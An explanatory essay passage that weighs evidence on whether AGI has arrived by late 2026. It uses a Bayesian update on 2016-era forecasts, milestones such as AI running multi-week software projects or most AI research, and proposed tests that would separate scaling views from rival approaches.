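As of October 2026, people don't agree that anyone has built an AGI, though a few say someone has. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had arrived. By AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The absence of AGI counts against forecasts that it would already be here. How much it counts against deep learning depends on how soon a successful version of deep learning should have produced it. Suppose someone in 2016 gave a 50% chance that deep learning would be enough. If it was enough, she expected a 20% chance of AGI by now, and otherwise only 2%. Since AGI hasn't arrived, she should now believe that deep learning is enough with probability

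$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 45\%$$

Her estimate has hardly moved. If she had expected an 80% chance of AGI by now in the worlds where deep learning was enough, her estimate would have fallen to about 17%. Most forecasts from 2016–2019 were closer to the first case, where the estimate hardly moves. Sutskever's four-year schedule was only the fastest one he considered, and about half of OpenAI's staff bet on AGI within 15 years, a period that hasn't ended yet.

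The definition of AGI also matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of their text for the research organisation RAND, and people reviewed and revised it.

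### What would change the score

Sarma and colleagues name two developments that should make people reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, a fifth of the roughly 80 working hours in a two-week project. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents had completed successfully needed human intervention.

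The same month, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share. If the share passed half and outside researchers confirmed it, that would be strong evidence that AGI was close. It would support Amodei's hypothesis in particular if the same models also improved at work that nobody had trained them on and that no program could score.

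Amodei would have reason to doubt his view if models kept improving at maths and programming for several years while their judgement about which research to do hardly improved. *From AGI to ASI* raises the related possibility that learning from human concepts leaves a model unable to form new ones from raw data. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before an important discovery, then checking whether it can make the discovery when given the observations that led to it. If otherwise very capable models repeatedly failed, that would count against text as a route to AGI, though not necessarily against networks that learn in other ways.

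LeCun and Sutton would have a much stronger case if someone built a system that learned from experience with far less data and then overtook language models at ordinary work. Marcus would need a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs to do the same. Scientific American describes a small example by Jiayuan Mao, who combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that works out how they are arranged. She said a network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid reached 92% with a hundredth as many. If a system that could do many kinds of work kept that advantage, it would be hard to call scaling enough. So far, the most general systems have been language models that use symbolic programs as tools.

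Smooth progress wouldn't show that deep learning had been enough. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that if language models stopped improving, companies would try the alternatives they already had and continue from the same point with whatever worked. A graph of AI abilities might then show only a few months' pause, even though the method had changed completely. To find out what was responsible, researchers would have to remove parts of the finished system, such as the tools, the reasoning training or the human feedback, and see how much of the work it could still do. Silver and colleagues did this kind of test when they ran AlphaGo without its value network or its playouts.
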